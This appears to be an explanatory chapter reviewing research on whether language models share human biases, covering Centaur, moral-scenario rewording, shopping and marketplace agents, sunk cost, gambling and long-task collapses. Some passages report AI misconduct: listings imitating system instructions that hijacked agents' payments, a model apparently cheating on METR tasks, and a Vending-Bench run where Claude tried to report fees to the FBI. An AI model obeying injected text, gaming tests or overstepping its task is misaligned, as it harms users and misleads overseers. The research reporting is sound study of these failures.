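Researchers have given models dozens or hundreds of human experiments and compared their answers with people's to see how much of human psychology models share overall. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes between doing this to find out whether a model can stand in for human participants, who are slow and expensive to recruit, and doing it to learn about the model itself.

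### Having a tendency and predicting it

A model can predict a human bias without sharing it, just as a waiter can know that diners like to order the second-cheapest wine without ever ordering it himself. A model's default behaviour is what it does when a user simply asks for a decision. In a prediction task, the user instead asks what most people would choose, or tells the model to answer as a particular person would.

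Broad mirroring is mainly a claim about default behaviour. A model could predict people perfectly on request and still make its own decisions by expected utility, as the rational-only view predicts. A model that imitates people badly may still have many biases when it isn't asked to imitate anyone. Many studies fail to distinguish imitation from default behaviour because they don't tell the model whether to answer as a person would or make its own decision.

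### Four levels of match

A model can match people at one level without matching them at another. Its answers may shift in the same direction as people's, and may also shift by the same amount. They may vary as much as people's answers do. At the most detailed level, the model predicts how each individual will answer.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and models to rate behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). In one item, someone stays behind to help a colleague jump-start a car and misses the start of a concert. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, almost exactly matched the average human rating, but its answers hardly varied. The last two rows of the table show a hypothetical calculation in which changing one trivial word raises both averages by 0.1 points.

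| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.90 | 2.96 |
| Standard deviation | 1.37 | 0.26 |
| Cohen's d for a shift of 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Expected t statistic, 100 answers per version | 0.5 | 2.7 |

A t statistic above about 2 counts as significant, so the same tiny shift would usually go undetected in people but be significant in the model. Low variation in a model's answers can inflate its effect sizes and produce significant effects where people show none, even if the wording moves both averages equally.

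However, as with GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, the human figure measures differences between people, while the model's measures differences between repeated runs of one prompt (ten in this case). Researchers often try to make the model's answers more varied by describing a different person in each prompt. Schröder and colleagues review several studies in which this did not make them as diverse as human answers.

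A model can match the spread of human answers without predicting which person will give which answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose a safe option. A model that picks the safe option at random 60% of the time reproduces the split, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always picks the safe option agrees 60% of the time, even though its answers have no spread. Scoring models on how often their single best guess is right therefore favors giving everyone the same answer.

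### Published experiments with models as participants

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) describes the best-known large-scale replication, in which Cui and colleagues gave models 154 psychological experiments from leading social science journals. GPT-4 reproduced most of the main effects (the effects of changing one factor) but a smaller share of the interactions (where one factor alters the effect of another). Its effects also tended to be larger than the human ones, and it often showed significant effects where the original studies had found none.

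This is respectable evidence that effects in models and people go in the same direction. Too little variation in the models' responses would produce both the inflated effect sizes and the extra effects, though these could have other causes. For example, a model may infer what an experimenter hopes to find and give answers that fit, even when the answers from people in the study did not.

Matching a published result does not necessarily mean matching people, as the failed human replication of the free-choice effect showed. The results were also already in print, so they may have contaminated the models' training data. Both problems make the models' failures more informative than their successes. A model that had memorized only the headline finding of each paper would do well on main effects and worse on interactions.

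### Models that are too accurate

Some early attempts to imitate people with language models failed because the models were too accurate. Aher and colleagues (2023) had models simulate many different participants in classic experiments, including one that asks people to estimate general-knowledge quantities. People's estimates vary widely, but the participants simulated by the more advanced models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave unnaturally accurate ones. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

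Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found something similar when they ran studies from a large psychology replication project on GPT-3.5. On some questions of opinion, nearly every run gave the same response. The researchers called this a "correct answer" effect, because the model responded as if these questions had one right answer.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices between gambles. The predicted choices followed expected value more closely than people's actual choices did. People make much the same mistake, because they also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behaviour.

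These results concern different abilities. The simulated participants in Aher's study could not imitate ignorance, but an assistant answering a factual question doesn't need to. Park's finding is closest to default behaviour, though it is better evidence that models answer uniformly than that they answer rationally, since a model can give the same biased answer every time. Liu's finding is only about prediction, but it is slight evidence against the idea that models exaggerate biases because they are forecasting what most people would choose, since forecasts that err towards rationality should make a bias smaller.

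All three studies used models that are now old, but later evidence mostly agrees with their findings. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* cites work by Kitadai and colleagues in which agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to the human results. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a range of models and found that they were more cooperative than people and differed less from one another. The reasoning models in Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik's 2026 gambling study also fit this pattern, choosing much as an ideal chooser would.

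Post-training may be part of the reason. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Marcel Binz and others, which found that post-training makes models less like people, regardless of the model's family or size or the aim of the training. If that holds for preferences as well as beliefs, it goes against Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human feedback made models' preferences more human. The finding also means that a pretrained model may imitate people better than the assistant developers build from it.

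### Centaur

Models might imitate people poorly only because they haven't been trained to do it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, trained a model to predict people's choices. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and describes each participant's session in plain English. In one task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and the text records each choice and the points it earned.

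They then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, using adapters that added 0.15% to its size. They trained it to predict only the human choices, not the text of the instructions.

To test the model, the researchers held back the responses of a tenth of the participants, along with some experiments unlike any in the training data. The score is the loss used in pretraining, averaged over the choices, so lower is better.

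| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tasks offer different numbers of options. A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models (both are geometric means). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, though the average advantage was small by the usual convention (d = 0.18). The 2024 preprint *Centaur* also reported that the model's uncertainty about a choice accounted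 for people's response times better than the other models' uncertainty did.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit such a model to one person and then predict that person's remaining choices. Here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to.

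Llama's score is arguably more relevant than Centaur's to whether ordinary models mirror people. Llama was not trained on any of the ten million choices, but it predicted people's responses nearly as well as models that psychologists designed for each task. However, its input included each participant's earlier choices, which helped it considerably.

### Predicting one step and acting alone

Knowing a participant's earlier choices makes the next one so much easier to predict that even a very crude model can look impressive. Suppose slot machine A pays well for 50 rounds and then B does, and a participant plays A 50 times and then B 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the model plays by itself, it will never switch machines, and switching is the behaviour the experiment was designed to study.

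Binz and colleagues knew of this problem and had Centaur play some tasks alone, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In a task about exploring unfamiliar options, it earned an average of 54.12 points, close to people's 52.78, and explored to a similar degree. In another task, where people differ in how far ahead they plan, Centaur's runs varied in much the same way. Most models don't match the spread in people's behavior. The training penalty may help explain why Centaur did, since it favors matching how often people make each choice.

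Centaur did worse in tests by Namazova and colleagues. When two slot machines swapped their chances of paying out, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched at all. The unmodified Llama predicted choices less accurately on this task but adapted in a more human way when it played alone. The comparison here was with a simple learning model, not real participants. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

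The two teams also disagree about the exploration task. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues looked at total points and an estimate of how strongly players sought information, whereas Namazova's team followed the choices round by round. Players can reach similar totals through different choices, which may explain part of the disagreement. Accurate prediction on a task did not guarantee human-like play on it, even when Centaur had trained on the task.

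### Does Centaur read the task?

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* on the four tasks where Centaur did best. They removed the instructions, kept only the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

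Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading instruction. When given only the sequence of choices, it outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, although it performed best with the intact prompt.

The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems, because the prompt still contained the choices of a real participant who had never received the instruction and had often pressed other keys. If a prompt shows someone ignoring an instruction 50 times, a good model should predict that they will ignore it again. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr, an outside researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said that four tasks did not refute the general approach but were enough to "shift the burden of proof" onto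 its defenders.

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt across 27 experiments. In one condition, the layout and the choices stayed, but placeholders replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they received. The models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from fine-tuning and fell below chance, so the order of choices cannot explain most of their success. These models learned from the same data as Centaur in nearly the same way, though Centaur itself was not among them.

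The same study offers less support for using these models as general simulators of human behaviour. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet trust their models' predictions only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. This is a much narrower scope than Binz and colleagues claim for Centaur, which they say covers "any experiment expressible in natural language".

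### Prediction and explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the model was not severely tested, lacks basic human limits and would offer no theoretical insight even if it behaved like a person. In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports complaints from critics that Centaur recalled far more digits than people can and responded at superhuman speed. Centaur exceeded the human limit on digit recall even though its training data, Psych-101, included a test of memory for digits.

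*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that a system like Centaur could model data from any source, human or not, and offers no mechanism of thought. This is a valid objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but a simulator can be useful without being one. Namazova and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Oh and Gobet likewise deny that their models are theories of cognition. They propose using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists know how far their own theories fall short.

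Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to study how people choose between two products rated by four experts. A reasoning model had generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people chose the product with fewer favourable ratings because the better experts liked it. After studying these choices, the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of its two parts, which fitted the data about as well as Centaur.

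### When a small change reverses the meaning

Schröder and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models still match people when a scenario changes. They took 30 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched people in earlier research, and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. A sample of 374 people rated either the original or the new versions.

| Scenario, with the change in wording | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
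|---|---|---|
| Helped a colleague jump-start a car and missed the start of a concert → their own wedding | 2.90 → 1.20 | 2.96 → 3.84 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios but at only 0.53 on the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Llama 3.1's and Centaur's ratings changed more, by 1.18 and 1.25 points, though still less than people's. On the reworded scenarios, Llama's ratings correlated with people's at 0.64 and Centaur's at 0.61, so training Centaur on ten million human choices did not improve the correlation here.

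Schröder and colleagues attribute this to how models generalise. A model should respond sensibly to text that resembles its training data, but two sentences can have nearly the same words and very different meanings. Models make similar errors on puzzles after experimenters remove the trap. The near-perfect match on the original scenarios was therefore poor evidence that the models judged behaviour as people do.

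The paper's title is still stronger than the experiment can support. None of the four models is newer than 2024, and the researchers chose rewordings that would expose this weakness. A stronger model might well notice that the prisoners are guilty. The advice to check a model against human answers in every new application is better supported. But following it removes much of the appeal of simulated participants, since someone who has collected the human answers may have little use for simulated ones.

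### "Just" a predictor

These failures don't show that models have no cognition. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss models as "just" next-word predictors or "just" machines without saying what capacity is missing. (Dirk Wulff is also one of Centaur's creators.) They write that the same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for reproduction. A simple training goal can produce a complicated system. The people who wrote the training text had motives, so a model might predict their words better by representing those motives.

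They also ask for consistent standards. If an elementary mistake proves that a model cannot think, then most people's wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem should raise doubts about whether they can think. Critics who object that a model only memorised its answers should show how much it relied on memory, and why that disqualifies it, given that people also use memory on reasoning tests.

Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt research that identifies particular deficits, so their argument does not rebut findings like those on the reworded scenarios. It removes a reason for ruling out human-like tendencies in advance, but experiments are still needed to determine which tendencies models have. They acknowledge that they make no positive case that models think.

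## Agents at work and what each answer predicts

An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and left to work towards a goal over many steps. Each step adds text to the agent's context, so an early mistake can influence everything that follows. A small bias in one answer might therefore grow over a long task, or it might disappear because the agent can look things up and correct itself.

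### Shopping on someone's behalf

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy things in it. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 pages with eight listings in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices.

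They then fitted a formula in which each feature adds to a listing's appeal, and the chance of buying it is proportional to e raised to its total appeal. For Claude, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.060, which multiplies a listing's odds of selection by e to the power of 1.060, or about 2.89. A listing with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, and the label raises them to 2.89 to 9, a 24.3% chance.

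| Change to a listing with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Sellers often hurry human shoppers with a label warning that only a few items remain. This label made Gemini less likely to buy and had no clear effect on the other two models.

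The formula also gives the chance that a shopper will choose each place on the page when all eight products are identical. A shopper who didn't care about position would choose each place 12.5% of the time.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
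| Bottom row, fourth column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

People also favour products near the top of a page and products that the shop endorses, and the agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are. Allouah and colleagues did not test people in the same shop, so only the directions of the effects can be compared. Each model had its own preferences between columns, so these have no obvious human counterpart. Row preferences can also change without warning, as when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Someone who knew human shoppers well would have predicted the effect of the endorsement, but not that the preview version would favour the bottom row.

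Some of these effects may be sensible, because an endorsement can be evidence of quality. Other results were plainly errors. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different listing 28.7% of the time. Telling the agents to ignore a listing's position did little to reduce its effect, which persisted when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page.

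### First offers and long lists

Agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, had to contact restaurants or building contractors and wait for offers. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1, which accepted later offers most often, still took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3% of the time.

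By contrast, the order of the search results hardly affected GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash in the market, although position strongly affected both models' choices in Allouah and colleagues' shop. The tasks may explain the difference, since agents in the shop chose directly from the page, while agents in the market used the list only to decide whom to contact.

The preference for first offers, which Microsoft's researchers describe as anchoring, is closer to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting the first option that seems good enough. Anchoring shifts an estimate towards a number. Satisficing suits people with little time better than an agent that can easily wait for two more messages, though it does harm only when a later offer is better.

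When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers received, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that unsuitable businesses made offers early and the agents accepted them. The result resembles the "paradox of choice", the idea that people choose worse when they have more options, but most of the agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so they were not overwhelmed by comparing a hundred offers.

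The researchers also tested sales tricks. False awards and invented reviews, which exploit human weaknesses, won extra payments from two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. Other businesses added text to their descriptions that imitated a system instruction to choose them. This often won all of the vulnerable models' payments, including GPT-4o's. A person who read such an instruction would be unlikely to feel obliged to obey it.

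Order effects may be stronger when an agent has to find its own evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional people and places, with short documents to search. One document on the first page of results supported the right answer, and another supported a wrong one. Putting the misleading document first led nine of the models to adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the tenth model's result unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, only one showed a detectable order effect. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

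Agents made these errors in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the correct document, but adopted it in 43% of the runs where it did not open that document. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, adopted the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the correct document. An operator could probably help Opus by making it read more, but this would help MiniMax much less.

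### Staying with a failing plan

In the psychologist Barry Staw's experiment on escalation of commitment, people put the most money into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. This suggests that they kept investing to avoid admitting a mistake.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Either the model or a predecessor had chosen one of a company's two divisions to receive $10 million for research. The model was told how that division had done since, and then divided another $20 million between the two. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that it gave to the division funded earlier.

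| Result of the first investment | The model had made it | A predecessor had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 4.65 | 5.18 |
| Good | 14.41 | 14.19 |

The model cut funding after bad results, and cut it slightly more when it had made the earlier decision itself, which is the reverse of the human pattern.

In another experiment by Barkett and colleagues, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive was getting divorced, had a child's college fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. The researchers conclude that models can escalate their commitment under enough pressure, but the prompt practically dictated the behaviour. Funding the division might even have served the executive's interests because of the stock options. The study also had no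 comparison group that faced the same pressures without an earlier investment, so its results can't show whether the model was committed to a past decision or playing a desperate character.

Barkett and colleagues also report that two models deliberating as equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, but that figure is hard to trust. Their table gives the average share for one division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other. Since the groups are almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73, but the same table lists it as 0.487.

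Later tests mostly agree with the first experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in any condition in gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue when they have already spent money. Kraishan's seven models had leaned slightly in the opposite direction from people.

Bose also showed that a prompt's wording can strongly encourage a human bias. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of participants' answers follow theirs. When the prompt presented the task as routine, gpt-oss-120B never followed the actors. When the prompt said that the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed them 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed with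 either prompt.

Xiao and Yu's agents did get stuck, but apparently not for the reason Staw gave. Nine models started with a record of ten search steps that had either failed or been neutral. Eight of them switched to a productive approach less often after the failed steps than after the neutral ones, by 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. Both records had the same structure and length, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Describing the work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

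When an agent keeps searching in the wrong place, the operator should change its record rather than replace the agent, because a new agent that inherits the same record would probably get stuck too. From outside, the agent looks like a manager who won't admit a mistake, for whom the usual remedy is to bring in someone new.

### Slot machines

Repeated gambling is a more demanding test than a single pair of options, because each result can influence the next bet. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models, most of them small, $100 each and a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning, and a win paid three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. A player interested only in the average payoff would stop immediately.

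When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rates ranged from 5% to 72%. Larger bets can ruin a player faster, so the researchers also ran games with the fixed bet set to the largest amount allowed when models chose their own bets. Models that chose their bets still went bankrupt more often, by an average across three models of 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the limit.

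In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it picked one bet at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the bankruptcies come from choosing a new bet after a loss. Part of the difference may be mechanical, though, since a player who loses $70 out of $100 cannot afford the same bet again.

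Their measure of loss-chasing has a similar problem. After a loss, free players' bets rose by 58% as a share of their remaining money. But someone who has $100, loses a $40 bet and then bets $40 again goes from betting 40% of their money to betting 67%, a rise of two-thirds, without increasing the bet. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the measure as exposure to risk.

In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also raised their targets during play in nearly half of those games, compared with 11% to 17% of games without that request.

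The models may have been playing a role, since a prompt that describes a casino game and asks for a target may suggest the part of a gambler. Some versions also hinted at hidden patterns. Lee and colleagues tested part of this objection by showing models an example game in which the player kept raising the stakes. This increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, so copying an example explains little. However, an explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that showed a gap. Such an instruction would probably not help a compulsive gambler as much, and the models may partly have been unsure what they were supposed to achieve. All of these controls kept the casino setting.

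The results may not carry over to leading models, and willingness to gamble has not risen or fallen steadily from one generation to the next. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 accepted gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss more often than GPT-3.5, which accepted them more often than GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Despair in long tasks

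Long-running agents sometimes produce text that reads like a breakdown. In 2025 Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly treated its stock as delivered and decided to close the business when sales stopped. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. In another run, a Gemini model narrated its own despair in the third person.

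That summer, users of Google's Gemini posted sessions in which the model failed to fix a program and then repeatedly called itself a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, described this as an annoying looping bug that the company was working to fix.

The content of such text is clearly human. Programmers write bitterly about themselves after hours of failure, and models are trained on a lot of what they wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments also showed that activity associated with desperation can change what a model does, so the words may be connected to its behavior. The repetition is less human, since few people write the same sentence dozens of times, but for a model each repetition makes another more probable. Andon Labs found no clear link between the collapses and when the context window filled up. This counts against a simple lack of memory as the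 cause, but not against repetition, because a few gloomy lines could start a loop long before the window is full.

An operator could edit the log of a collapsing run to test whether the collapse is a human-like reaction to failure or a loop sustained by the agent's own despairing remarks. The edit would replace those remarks with neutral ones of the same length and leave all the facts unchanged. If the agent then recovers, its own remarks were sustaining the collapse. If it despairs again, the repeated failures are probably enough to cause the despair.

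### What bias tests leave out

Tests adapted from human psychology can miss an important tendency, such as cheating on tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, but a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that the model completed many of the longer tasks by cheating.

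People cheat too, but the usual bias tests compare answers with and without an irrelevant detail, and cheating doesn't depend on such a detail. Greater rationality wouldn't prevent cheating either, because an agent whose only goal is a high score, and who can get one by exploiting a fault in the test, maximises its expected utility by doing so.

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, propose a broader measure. They argue that a model can have the right values after training and still fail to act on them. They call the shortfall rational value risk:

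risk = average utility of rational answers − average utility of the model's answers

For mathematics, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the rational answer is always the correct one and the risk is the error rate. Qwen2.5-72B has an error rate of 0.042 on a set of school-level problems and 0.885 on competition problems. This difference shows that the competition problems are harder, but not that the model knew what it valued and acted otherwise.

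For ordinary conversation, Qian and He used answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of perfectly rational ones. When Llama 3.1 8B scored the answers, DeepSeek's averaged 0.64 and Llama's own averaged 0.52. This comes closer to a gap between values and actions, since Llama apparently preferred answers that it didn't give. But Llama may have been unable to write the better answers, even if it could recognise them. To find a failure to act on values, researchers would need tasks on which the model can produce either answer, rates one as better, and then gives the other.

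### A purchasing agent and a failing contract

Suppose a company's purchasing agent must decide whether to keep a supplier of machine parts for the last six months of a contract. The company has already paid this supplier $120,000, and deliveries are often late.

| | Current supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Chance of a late delivery each month | 40% | 10% |
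| Cost of a late delivery | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected monthly cost | $13,200 | $11,800 |
| Expected cost over six months | $79,200 | $70,800 |
| Cost of switching | none | $3,000 |
| Total | $79,200 | $73,800 |

Switching saves $5,400 on average. The $120,000 doesn't appear in the calculation, because the company has spent it either way.

An operator would expect different mistakes from an agent depending on which of the four answers is right. For selective mirroring, the table describes an agent that calculates well but still seeks approval, a pattern the earlier evidence suggests.

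| Answer | What the agent is likely to do | Safeguard | First paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mirroring | Keep the supplier too often, especially if it made the original choice | Have someone else review renewals | Attribute the original choice to the agent, then to a predecessor |
| Rational-only view | Switch, if the figures are right | Check that the figures are correct and complete | Change the past spending from $120,000 to $12,000 |
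| Selective mirroring | Switch, unless a manager seems to like the supplier | Withhold managers' opinions until the agent has answered | Add or remove a manager's praise for the supplier |
| Machine-specific errors | Let the order of the offers or old entries in its log decide | Wait for all offers, try them in both orders and retest after every model update | Swap the order of the two offers |

Malberg and colleagues test for escalation of commitment with the method in the first row. They show the model a past decision and evidence that it was a mistake, then ask how strongly it intends to change course. Xiao and Yu's results suggest that this test will often miss a stuck agent, so an operator should also compare how the agent responds to the full log of failed efforts and to a neutral log of equal length.

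These invented results illustrate the harm a wrong assumption could do. Suppose the operator runs each version 100 times. The agent keeps the old supplier 42 times when it made the original choice and 40 times when a predecessor did. But it keeps the supplier 65 times when the old offer comes first and 17 times when that offer comes second.

An operator who assumed broad mirroring and moved renewals to a new agent would prevent two mistakes in 100, saving an average of $108 per contract. Asking the agent twice, once in each order, would help much more. If the two runs are independent, both favour the old supplier in 0.65 × 0.17 = 11% of cases, and they disagree in about 60%. If a person settles the disagreements correctly, at $200 each, mistakes fall from 41% to 11%, and the company saves about $1,500 per contract after paying for the reviews.

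An operator who held the rational-only view might check the figures, find them correct and stop there. The mistakes would then continue, costing an average of about $2,200 per contract. An operator who looked only for machine-specific errors could also miss mistakes. If a manager's praise is in the file, the agent may recommend the old supplier in both orders, and the operator will take the matching recommendations as a sign of reliability.

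Operators may prefer to let the agent decide when to ask a person. With these costs, it should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 200/5,400, or about 4%. But *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models differ greatly in how readily they hand over a decision, that neither their size nor their design predicts these differences, and that they misjudge their own accuracy. An overconfident agent could therefore make most of its mistakes without asking anyone. Stating the costs in the prompt and allowing extended thinking brought the models' decisions close to the best possible, though only on yes-or-no predictions with known costs.
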